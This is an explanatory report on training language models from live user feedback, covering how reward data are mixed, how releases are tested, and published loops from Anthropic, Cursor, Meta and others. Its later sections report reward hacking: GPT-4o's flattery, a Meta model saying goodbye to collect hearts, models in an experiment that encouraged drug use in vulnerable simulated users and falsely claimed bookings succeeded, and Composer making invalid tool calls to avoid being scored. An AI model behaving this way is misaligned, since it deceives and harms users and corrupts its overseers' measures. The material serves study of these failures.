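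Label quality should also affect the mixture. If a pair has the wrong answer marked as better with probability $e$, and the errors are random, its value for estimating which answer people prefer is proportional to $(1-2e)^2$. Old pairs made from complaints may be wrong 40% of the time, which gives 0.04. If trained raters are wrong 20% of the time, their pairs get 0.36, so one fresh pair is worth about nine old ones. Fifty thousand old pairs would then be worth about 5,600 fresh ones, enough to be worth keeping. The calculation doesn't hold if the old errors share a cause, such as customers rewarding flattery, because more data would make the wrong answer look more certain.

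| Choice | Starting point | Reason to change it |
|---|---|---|
| Share of old data | Half of each batch, from the most reliable and current records | Reduce it when removing old data doesn't hurt on any kind of request. Keep it for requests with few fresh labels. |
| Reward model | Refit on old and new pairs before each round of policy training | Refit sooner if agreement with raters falls on the current model's answers |
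| Pairs to compare | One answer from the current model and one from the previous model | Use two from the current model when it wins nearly every comparison |
| Requests to label | A random sample plus requests where the log is thin | Shift towards requests where reward models disagree |

When the company refits the reward model, it should keep the old pairs in the training set. Otherwise the reward model may stop penalizing faults that the current policy no longer shows, and the policy may drift back to them. Scores from two versions of the reward model aren't directly comparable, because the Bradley-Terry loss doesn't fix their zero point. A rise in average reward after refitting may therefore not reflect a better policy, so the company needs a fixed set of human comparisons to judge each version.

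Suppose raters have 100 hours before the next round, enough to compare 3,000 pairs of responses at two minutes each. The company could reserve 400 pairs on random requests to test the new model against the previous one, and never train on them. Another 1,000 pairs on random requests would go into training to keep the reward model accurate on ordinary traffic.

The remaining 1,600 judgements should go to the pairs where they are most likely to change something. To find those pairs, the company can train several reward models, each on a different random half of the labels, and look for pairs that the models rank differently. Agnihotri and colleagues use a similar method, randomly leaving out old comparisons to get a range of plausible reward functions. Reward models that make the same mistake will agree with one another, which is why the random pairs are also worth labelling.

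## Running the loop with fresh human feedback

A team that has moved to fresh feedback repeats one cycle. It serves a checkpoint, records the outputs and people's reactions, turns the reactions into rewards, updates the model, tests it for regressions (things the old checkpoint did well and the new one does badly), then releases or rejects it. Published cycles take from under two hours to about a week. A faster cycle isn't always better, because a small service can need months of traffic to find out whether a single release helped.

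### What each step costs

The served checkpoint should still vary its replies to low-risk questions, or the new log will have the same gaps as the old one. The router company also has to decide how many customers get the newest checkpoint. A small group limits the damage from a bad checkpoint but slows data collection and everything that depends on it.

The reactions can come from paid raters or from customers. Raters can compare two answers to the same question and can read risky answers before customers see them. However, 20,000 comparisons at two minutes each take 667 hours. Customers cost nothing extra and know whether the router works, but their reactions are noisy and concern one answer at a time, and a few customers may be hostile.

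Some of the feedback needed to compute the reward arrives late. A complaint comes within minutes, but a second ticket may take a week. If the company trains every Monday on the previous week, Sunday's replies will look better than Tuesday's because Sunday's customers haven't had time to come back. Waiting seven days before scoring each reply fixes this, but then all the data is at least a week old. It is probably more practical to train on quick reactions and use second tickets only when deciding whether to release the model, although training can then favour replies that please customers at first and fail later.

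For the update, the company chooses a batch size and a limit on how stale the data may be. If 10% of replies draw a complaint, nearly a fifth of 16-reply batches will contain no complaints, while a batch of 10,000 will contain about 1,000, give or take 60. But larger batches take longer to collect. Staleness depends on how much the model has changed since it wrote the replies, so it is more useful to count updates than hours. Data from an hour ago are stale if the model has been updated 100 times since.

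Regression tests take little effort to run, but their results are easy to misread. Suppose the old checkpoint passes 90% of 500 test conversations and the new one passes 87%. Because both took the same tests, the company can count the conversations where their results differ. If the new checkpoint fails 20 that the old one passed and passes only 5 that the old one failed, chance is a poor explanation for the gap. A gap of the same size could easily be chance if the two had taken separate tests. Some failures should block a release on their own, such as telling a customer to open a device that is plugged in.

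Somebody who didn't train the checkpoint also needs the power to stop its release, because the people who trained it will tend to give a good trial result more weight than a tester's vague worry. The company could let its head of customer support block any release, and set the serving system to restore the previous checkpoint automatically if complaints jump. After a rejection, training should restart from the last released checkpoint, or the next candidate may inherit the fault.

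### Weekly retraining with paid raters

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes an early loop at Anthropic. Crowdworkers held open-ended conversations with the company's models. At each turn they saw two replies, picked the more helpful and honest one, and continued from there. Because they were judging replies to their own requests, they didn't have to guess what the writer wanted, as Ouyang and colleagues' labellers did with other people's prompts.

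The team collected the helpfulness data in three stages. It first gathered 44,000 comparisons of replies from its initial 52-billion-parameter model. It then gathered another 52,000, mostly from a setup in which the model wrote 16 replies and a reward model picked the best. The last 22,000 came from models trained by reinforcement learning, which the team replaced roughly weekly for about five weeks.

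In each round, the team mixed the new comparisons with all the old ones, trained new reward models on the mixture, and trained new policies against them. Each policy was trained afresh instead of continuing from the previous week's. This takes more computing, but it keeps a chance flaw in one round's policy from carrying over to the next. Because reinforcement learning tends to make a model's replies more alike, the team served several checkpoints at once, from different rounds and different points in training. That kept some variety in the data and let the crowdworkers compare the checkpoints directly.

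Crowdworkers clearly preferred the models from this loop to models trained only on data from the first two stages, which Bai and colleagues call the static dataset. But the loop's models also had about 20% more data and better training settings, so the team ran a controlled comparison. They trained two policies with identical settings, each based on about 44,000 comparisons. One policy used only first-stage data, while the other used about 15,000 comparisons from each stage. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixture.

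This rules out dataset size and settings as the explanation, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the weekly loop. Only a third of the mixture came from the loop, and the second-stage data may have produced some or all of the gain. A policy trained on the same amount of data from only the first two stages would have shown whether the loop helped. Bai and colleagues also think their crowdworkers probably got better over the project, which would favour the later data. When the team reviewed its most productive workers, roughly 20 of them had supplied about 80% of the data. Anthropic's researchers agreed with crowdworkers' choices only about 63% of the time.

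The loop made it harder for crowdworkers to choose between replies, which is a sign that the replies were improving. The final reward model predicted their choices correctly 74% of the time on first-stage replies, 70% on second-stage replies and 67% on replies from the loop. Accuracy fell because the paired replies were getting closer in quality, but a team that watches only this accuracy might conclude that its reward model is getting worse.

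### Reward and distance from the starting model

Bai and colleagues found a regularity that helps with planning. For much of training, the gain in reward was roughly proportional to the square root of the KL divergence between the policy $\pi$ and the starting model $\pi_0$:

$$\text{gain in reward} \approx c\,\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)}$$

This is because, near the starting model, reward changes in proportion to the shift in probabilities, while KL divergence changes with the square of that shift. Suppose the starting model gives a good reply (reward 1) half the time and a bad reply (reward 0) the other half. Raising the probability of the good reply to 55% increases the average reward by 0.05 and produces a KL divergence of about 0.005. Raising it to 60% doubles the gain to 0.10 but quadruples the divergence to about 0.020.

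If the router company's first round gains one point of reward at a divergence of 10, it should therefore expect to gain a second point at a total divergence of about 40. Bai and colleagues conjecture that training in this region mostly selects among things the model could already do.

The reward in this relation is the reward model's score, which can keep rising after people stop noticing any improvement. To detect this, the team split its static data in half, fitted a reward model to each half, trained a policy against one and scored it with the other. The two models' scores agreed until about 150,000 training samples, after which the model used for training gave higher scores. The company can run the same check cheaply and stop training when the scores diverge. The check will miss any mistake that both halves of the data contain.

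### Cursor Tab and the decision to stay silent

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, trains its Tab model directly on what users do. The model predicts a programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion, which the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. It handles over 400 million requests a day, according to *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025). Wrong suggestions are distracting, so the model has to learn when to show nothing.

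Cursor could have trained a separate filter to block suggestions that users would probably reject. Instead it built the decision into the reward. In a simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25 and silence earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the average reward for showing the suggestion is

$$0.75\,p - 0.25\,(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

This is positive only when $p$ is above 25%. At a 40% chance of acceptance, the expected reward for showing the suggestion is 0.15, so the model should show it. At 10%, the expected reward is $-0.15$, so the model should stay silent. The same method works for any threshold $t$, with a reward of $1-t$ for acceptance and $-t$ for rejection. If rejection carried no penalty, showing a suggestion would never score worse than staying silent. Jain adds that the real reward is more complicated and also depends on the suggestion's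 size and on possible jumps to other places in the code.

A help desk could use the same design to decide when to hand a customer to a human. If the router company gives a reward of 0.3 for a solved problem, −0.7 for a failed attempt and 0 for a handover, its assistant should attempt an answer only when it has at least a 70% chance of solving the problem.

Cursor updates the model with a policy gradient, which raises or lowers the probability of each action in proportion to its reward:

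$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}_{s,\;a \sim \pi}\big[R(s,a)\,\nabla \log \pi(a \mid s)\big]$$

Here $s$ is the state of the user's code, $a$ the model's action, $R$ the reward and $J$ the average reward. $J$ averages over actions from the current policy, so after an update the old samples no longer fit the formula. Cursor therefore deploys the new checkpoint to users and collects their reactions before the next step. In September 2025, one round took 1.5 to 2 hours.

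Jain reports that the resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor and had a 28% higher accept rate. If both are relative changes on similar traffic, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), while the number of rejected ones fell. The old model's accept rate would have risen by about 27% if it had withheld 21% of its suggestions, all of them ones that users would have rejected. The figures therefore fit a model that learned when not to make a suggestion and not much else, which is still useful and is what the reward was designed to teach.

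These are Cursor's own figures, and no outside team has replicated them. Jain doesn't give the original accept rate or describe how the company compared the models. *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025) describes how RLinf, an outside team, rebuilt the method with Continue, an open-source coding assistant. The rebuilt software logs a rejection if the user makes another edit or doesn't press Tab within ten seconds. But RLinf didn't have enough real users, so it used a language model to score the completions from 0 to 10 instead. Training raised a small model's average score from 4.5 to 6.9, above the 6.5 of a model about 20 times larger. This suggests the training code works, but it gives little evidence about whether programmers would accept more suggestions.

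Live use also limited the RLinf team's choice of algorithm. Methods that compare several answers to the same request don't suit it, because each request gets one answer and one reaction. The team instead used a version of PPO without a value network, which gives noisier updates.

### Composer's five-hour cycle

Cursor later applied the approach to Composer, a model that edits files and runs commands on a programmer's behalf. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues (March 2026), describes a cycle of about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current checkpoint, turns users' responses into rewards and updates all the model's weights. It then runs regression tests and deploys the new checkpoint if they show no significant decline. Jackson and colleagues don't say who makes the final decision to deploy.

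The short cycle keeps the data almost entirely on-policy, but Cursor describes the signal as noisy and says that progress takes large batches. Cursor has enough traffic for these, and Composer usually gets a reaction within an hour of suggesting an edit. Cursor expects feedback to become rarer as the model takes on longer tasks and users come back only every few hours, but each reaction should be more informative because it will be about a finished piece of work.

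The regression tests matter because a model can raise its reward in ways nobody wanted, as Composer did. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), by Cursor's research team, lists the company's tests. The main benchmark, CursorBench, uses tasks from its own engineers' coding sessions. The median request is only 390 characters long and calls for 181 changed lines of code. Other tests cover ambiguous requests, instruction following, code quality, interruptions, and whether the model leaves code alone when the user only asked a question. During training, each evaluation runs on a fixed copy of the production software, so a change in the editor can't be mistaken for a change in the model.

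For Composer 1.5, Jackson and colleagues report three results from a randomised trial:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| The model's edit stays in the code | +2.28% |
| The user sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Response time | −10.3% |

All three changes are improvements, and the first is a better measure than acceptance because it counts code that people kept. But these too are the company's own unreplicated figures, without baselines, sample sizes or margins of error, and it isn't clear whether the percentages are relative changes. According to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, the company still ships improved checkpoints several times a day. This shows that it finds the loop worth running, but doesn't measure the benefit.

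### OpenClaw-RL and the next message

Cursor built its loop around one product. *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents open-source software for running a similar loop with OpenClaw, an assistant that people run on their own computers, and with other agents. The software has four components that run independently: a server that answers requests, the environment (a user's device or a test machine), a judge, and a trainer. The judge can score earlier replies while the server answers new requests, so users never wait for training. Only the agent's main replies and tool results become training data, not housekeeping requests such as organising its memory.

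When the next message or tool result arrives, the judge reads it together with the action before it. The judge scores the action +1, −1 or 0 several times, and the majority score becomes the reward. If it finds a usable correction in the message, it also writes a short hint. "Thanks, that worked" leads to +1 and no hint. "That's the button on the old model" leads to −1, and the hint might be to check the model number before describing the button.

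The trainer uses the vote as an ordinary reward for the whole reply. It uses the hint for self-distillation, in which the model rescores its reply with the hint in its context instead of the user's whole message. Some hints change the token probabilities drastically, so the judge writes several and the software picks the one that changes the model's most likely next tokens the least. A cap limits how much any one token can contribute.

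To test this, Wang and colleagues had a language model play three users. A student wanted homework answers without bold text, numbered lists or other signs of AI. A teaching assistant wanted grading comments of at least 100 tokens, and a teacher wanted warm phrases such as "well done!" The agent, a 4-billion-parameter model, trained after every 16 samples. It succeeded when its first reply satisfied the user's preference in three sessions in a row, before the user had mentioned it. The table shows the average number of sessions needed. Mem0 and Cognee are tools that store information from past sessions without changing the model's weights.

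| Method | One model shared by all three | A separate model for each |
|---|---|---|
| Votes and hints | 10.3 | 15.0 |
| Votes only | 14.1 | 21.1 |
| Hints only | 29.7 | 29.4 |
| Mem0 | 14.5 | 15.1 |
| Cognee | 14.9 | 15.1 |

Using both votes and hints clearly worked better than using either alone, but the choice of hints mattered. In a run with a 32-billion-parameter model, adding randomly chosen hints to votes didn't help (16.1 sessions, compared with 15.8 for votes alone), while adding well-chosen hints reduced the number to about 12.5.

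The case for changing weights rather than storing notes is much weaker. With a separate model for each user, the two approaches tied. Sharing a model helped the training methods, but one reply can satisfy all three preferences by being plain, long and warm. Real users who share a model will often want opposite things. Stored notes are also easier to delete when someone asks. Wang and colleagues reply that notes make every prompt longer, which is true and may matter at scale.

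The users in this test were all simulated and applied simple rules consistently, which is probably why batches of 16 were enough. In other tests, the judge scored each step of longer tasks using tool results or changes on the screen. Adding those scores to the reward for the final outcome raised performance from 0.19 to 0.25 for an agent that used tools to solve math problems and from 0.31 to 0.33 for one that operated a graphical interface. The graphical interface agent was tested on tasks from its training set.

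OpenClaw-RL's four components don't include a release test. The router company would have to add one, since otherwise a new checkpoint could reach customers after 16 reactions.

### Writing the lessons down first

Dong, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models*, drop the reward altogether. After each recorded interaction, the model writes one or two general lessons and adds them to a list. The training stage then teaches the model to act as if it had the list in front of it. The model $\pi$ answers a stored situation $x$ without the lessons $e$, and training brings its token probabilities closer to those of a frozen copy that can read them:

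$$\min_{\pi}\; \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{frozen}}(\cdot \mid e, x)\big)$$

The improved model goes back into use, and the records it produces become the data for the next round of training. Training needs only the stored records, so a company could run it without access to its customers' devices.

The model played two small text games, Frozen Lake and Sokoban, without being told the rules. The table gives the share of games won in the first round, first with the material in the prompt and then after training on it. "Raw records" are the game transcripts themselves.

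| Game and model | Material | In the prompt | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban, 4B model | None | 7.5% | n/a |
| | Raw records | 10.9% | 7.8% |
| | Lessons | 18.2% | 21.4% |
| Frozen Lake, 1.7B model | None | 7.3% | n/a |
| | Lessons from a 4B model | 18.0% | 22.7% |
| | Its own lessons | 23.8% | 31.1% |

The lessons were essential, since training on raw records achieved almost nothing. Surprisingly, the small model did better with its own lessons than with a larger model's. Dong and colleagues suggest that the larger model's strategies were too advanced for it. Training the model on its own answers largely preserved its score on a separate instruction-following test, but the score fell when they trained it on answers from the copy that could read the lessons.

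These games are about the easiest setting one could choose, because the rules never change and the feedback on whether a move worked is always accurate. A customer may be wrong about why the router started working again, and a lesson drawn from that mistake would reach every customer. Lessons are in plain language, though, so the router company's staff could read the list and remove mistakes before training, which they couldn't do with half a million rewards.

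The published loops differ most in who supplies the reactions and what stands between a new checkpoint and its users:

| Loop | Who or what reacts | One round | Check before release | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues | Paid crowdworkers | About a week | Crowdworkers compare checkpoints | Controlled comparison, judged by crowdworkers |
| Cursor Tab | Users | 1.5 to 2 hours | Not described | Company's figures for two models |
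| Composer | Users | About 5 hours | Regression tests | Company's randomised trial |
| OpenClaw-RL | Simulated users and software | 16 samples in the user tests | None among its components | Sessions needed to satisfy simulated users |
| Online Experiential Learning | Text games | 20 or 100 training steps | None; the last checkpoint goes out | Share of games won |

### How many replies a release trial needs

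Suppose 10% of the router company's replies draw a complaint, and the company hopes a new checkpoint will cut that to 9.5%. It gives half its customers the old checkpoint and half the new one. It wants an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of this size, and only a 5% chance of reporting a difference if there is none. The number of replies needed in each group is roughly

$$n \approx \frac{16\,\bar p\,(1-\bar p)}{\delta^2} = \frac{16 \times 0.0975 \times 0.9025}{0.005^2} \approx 56{,}000$$

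where $\bar p$ is the average of the two complaint rates and $\delta$ is the difference between them. The 16 comes from rounding up $2 \times (1.96 + 0.84)^2$, in which 1.96 corresponds to the 5% and 0.84 to the 80%. Because the difference is squared, halving it quadruples the number of replies.

If the company's log covers a year, about 7,700 replies a week get a follow-up message that could contain a complaint. The trials would take this long:

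| Complaint rate falls from 10% to | Replies in each group | Length of trial |
|---|---|---|
| 9.5% | 56,000 | 15 weeks |
| 9% | 14,000 | 4 weeks |
| 8% | 3,300 | 6 days |
| 5% | 440 | 1 day |

These figures are optimistic because they treat replies as independent. Each conversation has two replies with follow-ups, and a customer who complains about one is more likely to complain about the other. If the correlation between the two complaints is 0.2, the trial needs 20% more replies. A cautious rollout that gives the new checkpoint to only one customer in ten lengthens the trial much more, to 2.8 times as long as with an even split. With both adjustments, detecting the half-point fall would take about 48 weeks.

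Cursor Tab handles 400 million requests a day, or 112,000 in about 24 seconds. Not every request leads to a suggestion, and one programmer makes many requests, but the gap is still very large. Detecting Composer's published improvement would also take a large trial. If dissatisfied follow-ups started at 10% and fell by 3.13% in relative terms, to about 9.7%, each group would need about 145,000 replies. A company without Cursor's traffic could release updates as often but couldn't tell whether they helped.

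Frequent trials give false positives even with plenty of data. A five-hour cycle can produce 33 checkpoints in a week. If none of them differed from its predecessor, one or two would still show a significant difference at the 5% level.

### What a small service can do instead

The router company can still retrain every week, but a week's trial is unlikely to confirm a small improvement. With 7,700 replies split evenly, the trial can reliably detect only a change of about two points or more. It can therefore catch serious harm, but a result of "no significant difference" doesn't rule out smaller harm. To show improvement, the company needs comparisons by paid raters or one larger release that combines several weeks of changes.

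Small losses can also add up unnoticed. If ten releases each raise the complaint rate by 0.2 points, the rate rises by two points, but each release's own trial would probably miss the change. The company can catch the combined loss by keeping a random group of customers on an old checkpoint for a few months and comparing them with everyone else. Detecting a two-point difference takes only a few thousand replies in each group. Both groups should get corrections to facts such as the refund period, so that nobody receives a wrong answer for the sake of a trial.

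Another option is to use users' reactions only to evaluate the trained model. Snowflake, a data company, did this with an autocomplete model for database queries that serves up to 70,000 users a day. A language model supplied the reward during training. Users accepted 26.35% of the new model's suggestions, compared with 17.80% for the previous model, even though the new model made 20% more suggestions. These are again the company's own figures, and they compare two separate seven-day periods rather than random groups, so changes in the users or their work could explain part of the gain. A randomized trial would detect a difference of that size with about 400 suggestions in each group, which a small service could collect in days.

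## When the model learns to please or exploit the people who rate it

Snowflake used its customers' reactions only to test the finished model, so the model couldn't learn to exploit them during training. When reactions become the reward, training reinforces any behavior that gets good reactions. This may include correct answers, flattery, false reports of success or ways to avoid being scored. The last three are forms of reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure.

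New human judgements can correct a reward model that predicts people's preferences wrongly, but they won't help if people themselves prefer the worse reply.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. By the weekend people were noticing that the model gave excessive and often inappropriate praise, according to Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* (2025). Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the model's hidden instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

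In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Its second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), followed on 2 May. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One of them added a reward based on thumbs-ups and thumbs-downs. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (flattery and excessive agreement). It called this an early assessment and published no experiment that removed one change at a time, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the thumb ratings contributed.

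Some invented scores show how this can happen. Suppose training adds approval to quality with a weight of $w$:

$$\text{reward} = \text{quality} + w \times \text{approval}$$

Suppose a flattering reply scores 0.6 for quality and 0.9 for approval, while a candid reply scores 0.8 and 0.6. With a weight of 1 on quality and $w$ on approval, their rewards are $0.6 + 0.9w$ and $0.8 + 0.6w$, so the flattering reply earns more once $w$ exceeds two thirds. At $w = 0.5$, the candid reply earns more, 1.10 to 1.05. But if other changes to training cut the weight on quality to 0.7, the flattering reply earns more, 0.87 to 0.86, even though $w$ is still 0.5. Testing the new approval reward on its own would not have revealed this problem.

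Keeping the weight on approval below two thirds isn't safe either. If the two replies start out equally likely and the KL penalty coefficient β is 0.05, the trained model gives the flattering reply about 2% of the time with no weight on approval, 27% at a weight of 0.5, and 88% at a weight of 1.

OpenAI's offline tests, including tests of the model's behaviour, generally looked good, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Users in a small randomised trial seemed to like the model. Some expert testers, who chat with each model before launch, reported that it felt slightly off. OpenAI released it because of the users' reactions and later called that the wrong decision.

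The trial was poorly suited to catching this fault because it measured users' ratings, preferences and usage. If flattery earns thumbs-ups in training, it will probably earn them in a trial too. The expert testers judged by a different standard, so their unease, though vague, was more useful evidence than it seemed.

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let behaviour problems block a launch, even when the evidence is qualitative and the trial results are good. It also promised to give hands-on testing more weight, consider an optional early-access stage and announce even subtle updates. In its first explanation, OpenAI had also said it planned to weight long-term satisfaction heavily.

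OpenAI has since retired GPT-4o and says that GPT-5 cut sycophancy by more than two thirds compared with its predecessor, according to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*. An outside study found that GPT-5.2 handled safety substantially better than GPT-4o. At least 13 lawsuits allege harm from GPT-4o, though the allegations don't establish that it caused the harm.

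### Short-term approval and long-term benefit

People often like flattery while they are receiving it. In one experiment from *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 participants talked briefly with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging assistant, then chose one to continue with. They chose the sycophantic assistant 54.6% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. Those who chose it were especially likely to say it had understood them best, but no more likely than the others to say it had given the most useful advice.

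A sycophantic response may harm someone outside the conversation, who can't rate it. The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize* describes three experiments that Myra Cheng, Dan Jurafsky and colleagues ran with 2,405 participants. A single interaction with a sycophantic model made people up to 28% less willing to apologise or resolve a conflict, yet they preferred the sycophantic models.

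*Who's in Charge?* (2026) finds similar evidence in users' thumb ratings of real conversations with Anthropic's Claude. Conversations with moderate or severe potential to disempower the user had a higher share of thumbs-ups than average. This is suggestive, but it doesn't show that the disempowering parts caused the higher ratings, because the ratings cover whole conversations and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different reply.

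*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) traces how a bias in people's comparisons becomes a bias in the model. As *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) summarises the argument, the direction of the change depends on a covariance between agreement and learned reward among the starting model's replies. Let $A$ be 1 for a reply that agrees with the user and 0 for any other, and let $p$ be the share that agree. Then

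$$\mathrm{Cov}(A, r) = p(1-p)\,\big(\bar r_{\text{agree}} - \bar r_{\text{other}}\big)$$

where the last two terms are the average rewards of the two groups. If agreeing replies score higher on average, training will at first produce more of them. Suppose that 30% of the router company's replies accept the customer's own diagnosis, and that each of these scores 0.1 more than any other reply. With a β of 0.1, their share rises to 54%.

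Customers are sometimes right, so the company can't just minimise agreement. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* proposes a constraint that stops agreement from rising during this training and otherwise keeps the policy as close as possible to the one ordinary training would produce. This removes the amplification but leaves any earlier flattery in place. It could also block a justified rise in agreement, for example if the old assistant wrongly contradicted customers.

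Another option is to ask people for ratings later. *RLHS* (2025) contrasts foresight feedback, in which people rate a reply by how they expect things to turn out, with hindsight feedback, which they give after seeing the outcome. A reply can influence what people expect, so under foresight feedback a model can earn a good rating by promising that a reset will definitely work. In the paper's method, raters see a simulated outcome before they judge. The router company can get real outcomes by waiting a week, so it doesn't have to rely on a simulator's accuracy.

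Long-term satisfaction is still a kind of approval. Someone may return to a chatbot every day because it helps them, or because they have come to depend on it. If they asked for help fixing a router, a router that still works a week later is better evidence that the chatbot helped, but there is no equivalent check for a conversation about a marriage.

### What happened when Meta rewarded hearts

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, increased the weight on approval in steps and tested the results on real users. They measured approval by the "Love" reaction, a heart that users of the Meta AI chatbot can attach to a reply. Only about 0.1% of replies get one. They chose it partly because it predicted return visits. Each 10-point rise in the share of hearts on a user's first day went with 8% higher odds of the user being active in the second week. This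 is only a correlation, since people who already like the chatbot will tend both to give hearts and to return.

Meta trained a reward model, P[Love], on a million replies to estimate the probability that a reply would get a heart. Replies with hearts made up 10% of the training set so that the model had enough examples. Across ten versions of the chatbot, P[Love]'s average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts in live trials. But Meta hadn't trained those versions directly on hearts, so the correlation is weak evidence of how well P[Love] predicts hearts for replies that training has pushed towards a high P[Love] score.

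Han and colleagues then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, varying the weight on P[Love] while keeping the weights on helpfulness and safety at 0.7 and 0.3. Each version answered at least a million prompts in a randomised trial.

| | Weight 0 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts, compared with weight 0 | n/a | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score, compared with weight 0 | n/a | −4% | −16% |
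| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The safety score also fell, by similar amounts in both versions trained on hearts. Even the largest gain is small in absolute terms, from about 100 to 128 hearts per 100,000 replies. The 9.7% gain is barely distinguishable from chance, because its confidence interval starts at about 0.7%. The interval is calculated as if every reply were independent. If repeated reactions from the same users raised the variance by 20%, the gain would no longer be significant at the 5% level.

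The goodbyes appeared because people often leave a heart as they finish a conversation. In the training data, replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average reply to get a heart. The version with the highest weight repeatedly said goodbye to a user who was typing gibberish. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the version trained without them.

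However, the goodbyes can explain only a little of the gain. If an extra 2.1% of replies contain "bye" and earn hearts at twice the average rate, the total rises by about 2%, not 28%. Most of the rest probably came from the more cheerful tone that Han and colleagues found. The biggest increases were in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. A filter on the word "bye" would therefore leave most of the change in place.

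A cheerful tone may be an improvement for some users, but it came with a lower helpfulness score. P[Love] was also poor at distinguishing factual replies from false ones and sometimes penalised justified refusals. Filtering the training data barely helped.

Han and colleagues suggest rewarding P[Love] only when the helpfulness score is high. In a weighted sum, enough approval can make up for any loss of quality, but a minimum standard prevents this. With a minimum quality of 0.7, the flattering reply in the earlier example fails whatever the weight on approval. This approach depends on the helpfulness model being right, and they left it for future work. Instead, they tried several weights and judged 0.1 a healthy balance.

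### Simulated users who could be manipulated

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, looked for more serious harm. They started with Llama 3 8B, a small model with safety training, and had language models play the users and rate its replies. After each round they applied KTO to the best-rated and worst-rated conversations, then collected new ones from the updated model. They built four settings:

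| Setting | What earned good feedback | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style chat | Support for a harmful wish, such as using drugs again | To encourage the wish |
| Booking a trip | Not mentioning a booking error that the user couldn't see | To claim success, or to talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice about a first risky act | The user acting and then having a good experience | To leave out the dangers |
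| Political questions | Agreement with the user's view | To agree with extreme views |

These behaviours appeared within a few rounds. Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters developed similar ones.

In the therapy setting, not every user would realistically reward encouragement to take drugs. Williams and colleagues therefore made only some users vulnerable, as few as 2%. The model learned to encourage those users to take drugs and to give the rest appropriate advice.

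A simple example shows why such a small share is enough. Suppose the 2% of users who are vulnerable rate encouragement 1 and good advice −1, while everyone else does the reverse. Giving everyone good advice earns an average of 0.96, and giving everyone encouragement earns −0.96. A model that can tell the two groups apart and gives each the response it prefers earns 1. The extra 0.04 comes entirely from harming the vulnerable users, but it would look like a small improvement on a chart of average satisfaction.

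The model could tell the groups apart because each conversation began with a description of the user. Vulnerable users were, for example, gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Williams and colleagues report that the result held even when the description didn't say that these users were gullible.

Public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity mostly failed to detect the harm. Scores often stayed the same even when all users were vulnerable, and when 2% were, they matched the original model's. A language model could detect overt cases when it read conversations like those used in training, but it was less reliable on subtle ones, such as discouraging a booking.

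Williams and colleagues tried two fixes. They first mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data. Harmful behaviour didn't fall by much, even when these examples made up 75% of the data. Benchmark scores did improve, so the model looked safer than it was. They then had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before each update. This helped in some settings, though no version of the filter worked best in all of them. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the false claims of success, but the model learned to discourage users from booking instead.

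The filter removed the lies, but users still gave poor ratings when they heard about an error, so the ratings still favored lying. Taking this part of the reward from the booking system would make more sense. If the router company's assistant says it has ordered a replacement, the reward should depend on whether the order exists.

Williams and colleagues built the weaknesses into the simulated users, so the experiment can't show how many real people have them. They concede that the risky-advice setting is unrealistic, but argue that their result would hold even if only a small minority of users rated this way. They didn't test the model on real people, partly for ethical reasons.

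Real feedback is also much scarcer than in the experiment. At the rate Meta's users leave hearts, a million replies would get about 20 hearts from a 2% minority, which is very little to learn from. A billion replies would get about 20,000, so the risk probably grows with the size of the service. The experiment supports the claim that ordinary training can teach a model to identify and exploit a vulnerable minority when their feedback rewards it and the conversation reveals who they are, but it can't be used to estimate how often this happens in practice.

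### Gaps in Composer's reward

The router company's pipeline could create the wrong incentive even if every customer rated honestly. Jackson and colleagues describe two such faults that Cursor found in Composer.

Composer uses tool calls to read files and run commands. Cursor originally discarded training examples with invalid calls, so Composer received no penalty for them. Because failed tasks earned a negative reward, Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. For example, if success earns 1 and failure earns −1, attempting a task with a 30% chance of success earns −0.4 on average, so an invalid call that scores 0 is better. Cursor fixed the problem by keeping invalid calls in the data as negative examples.

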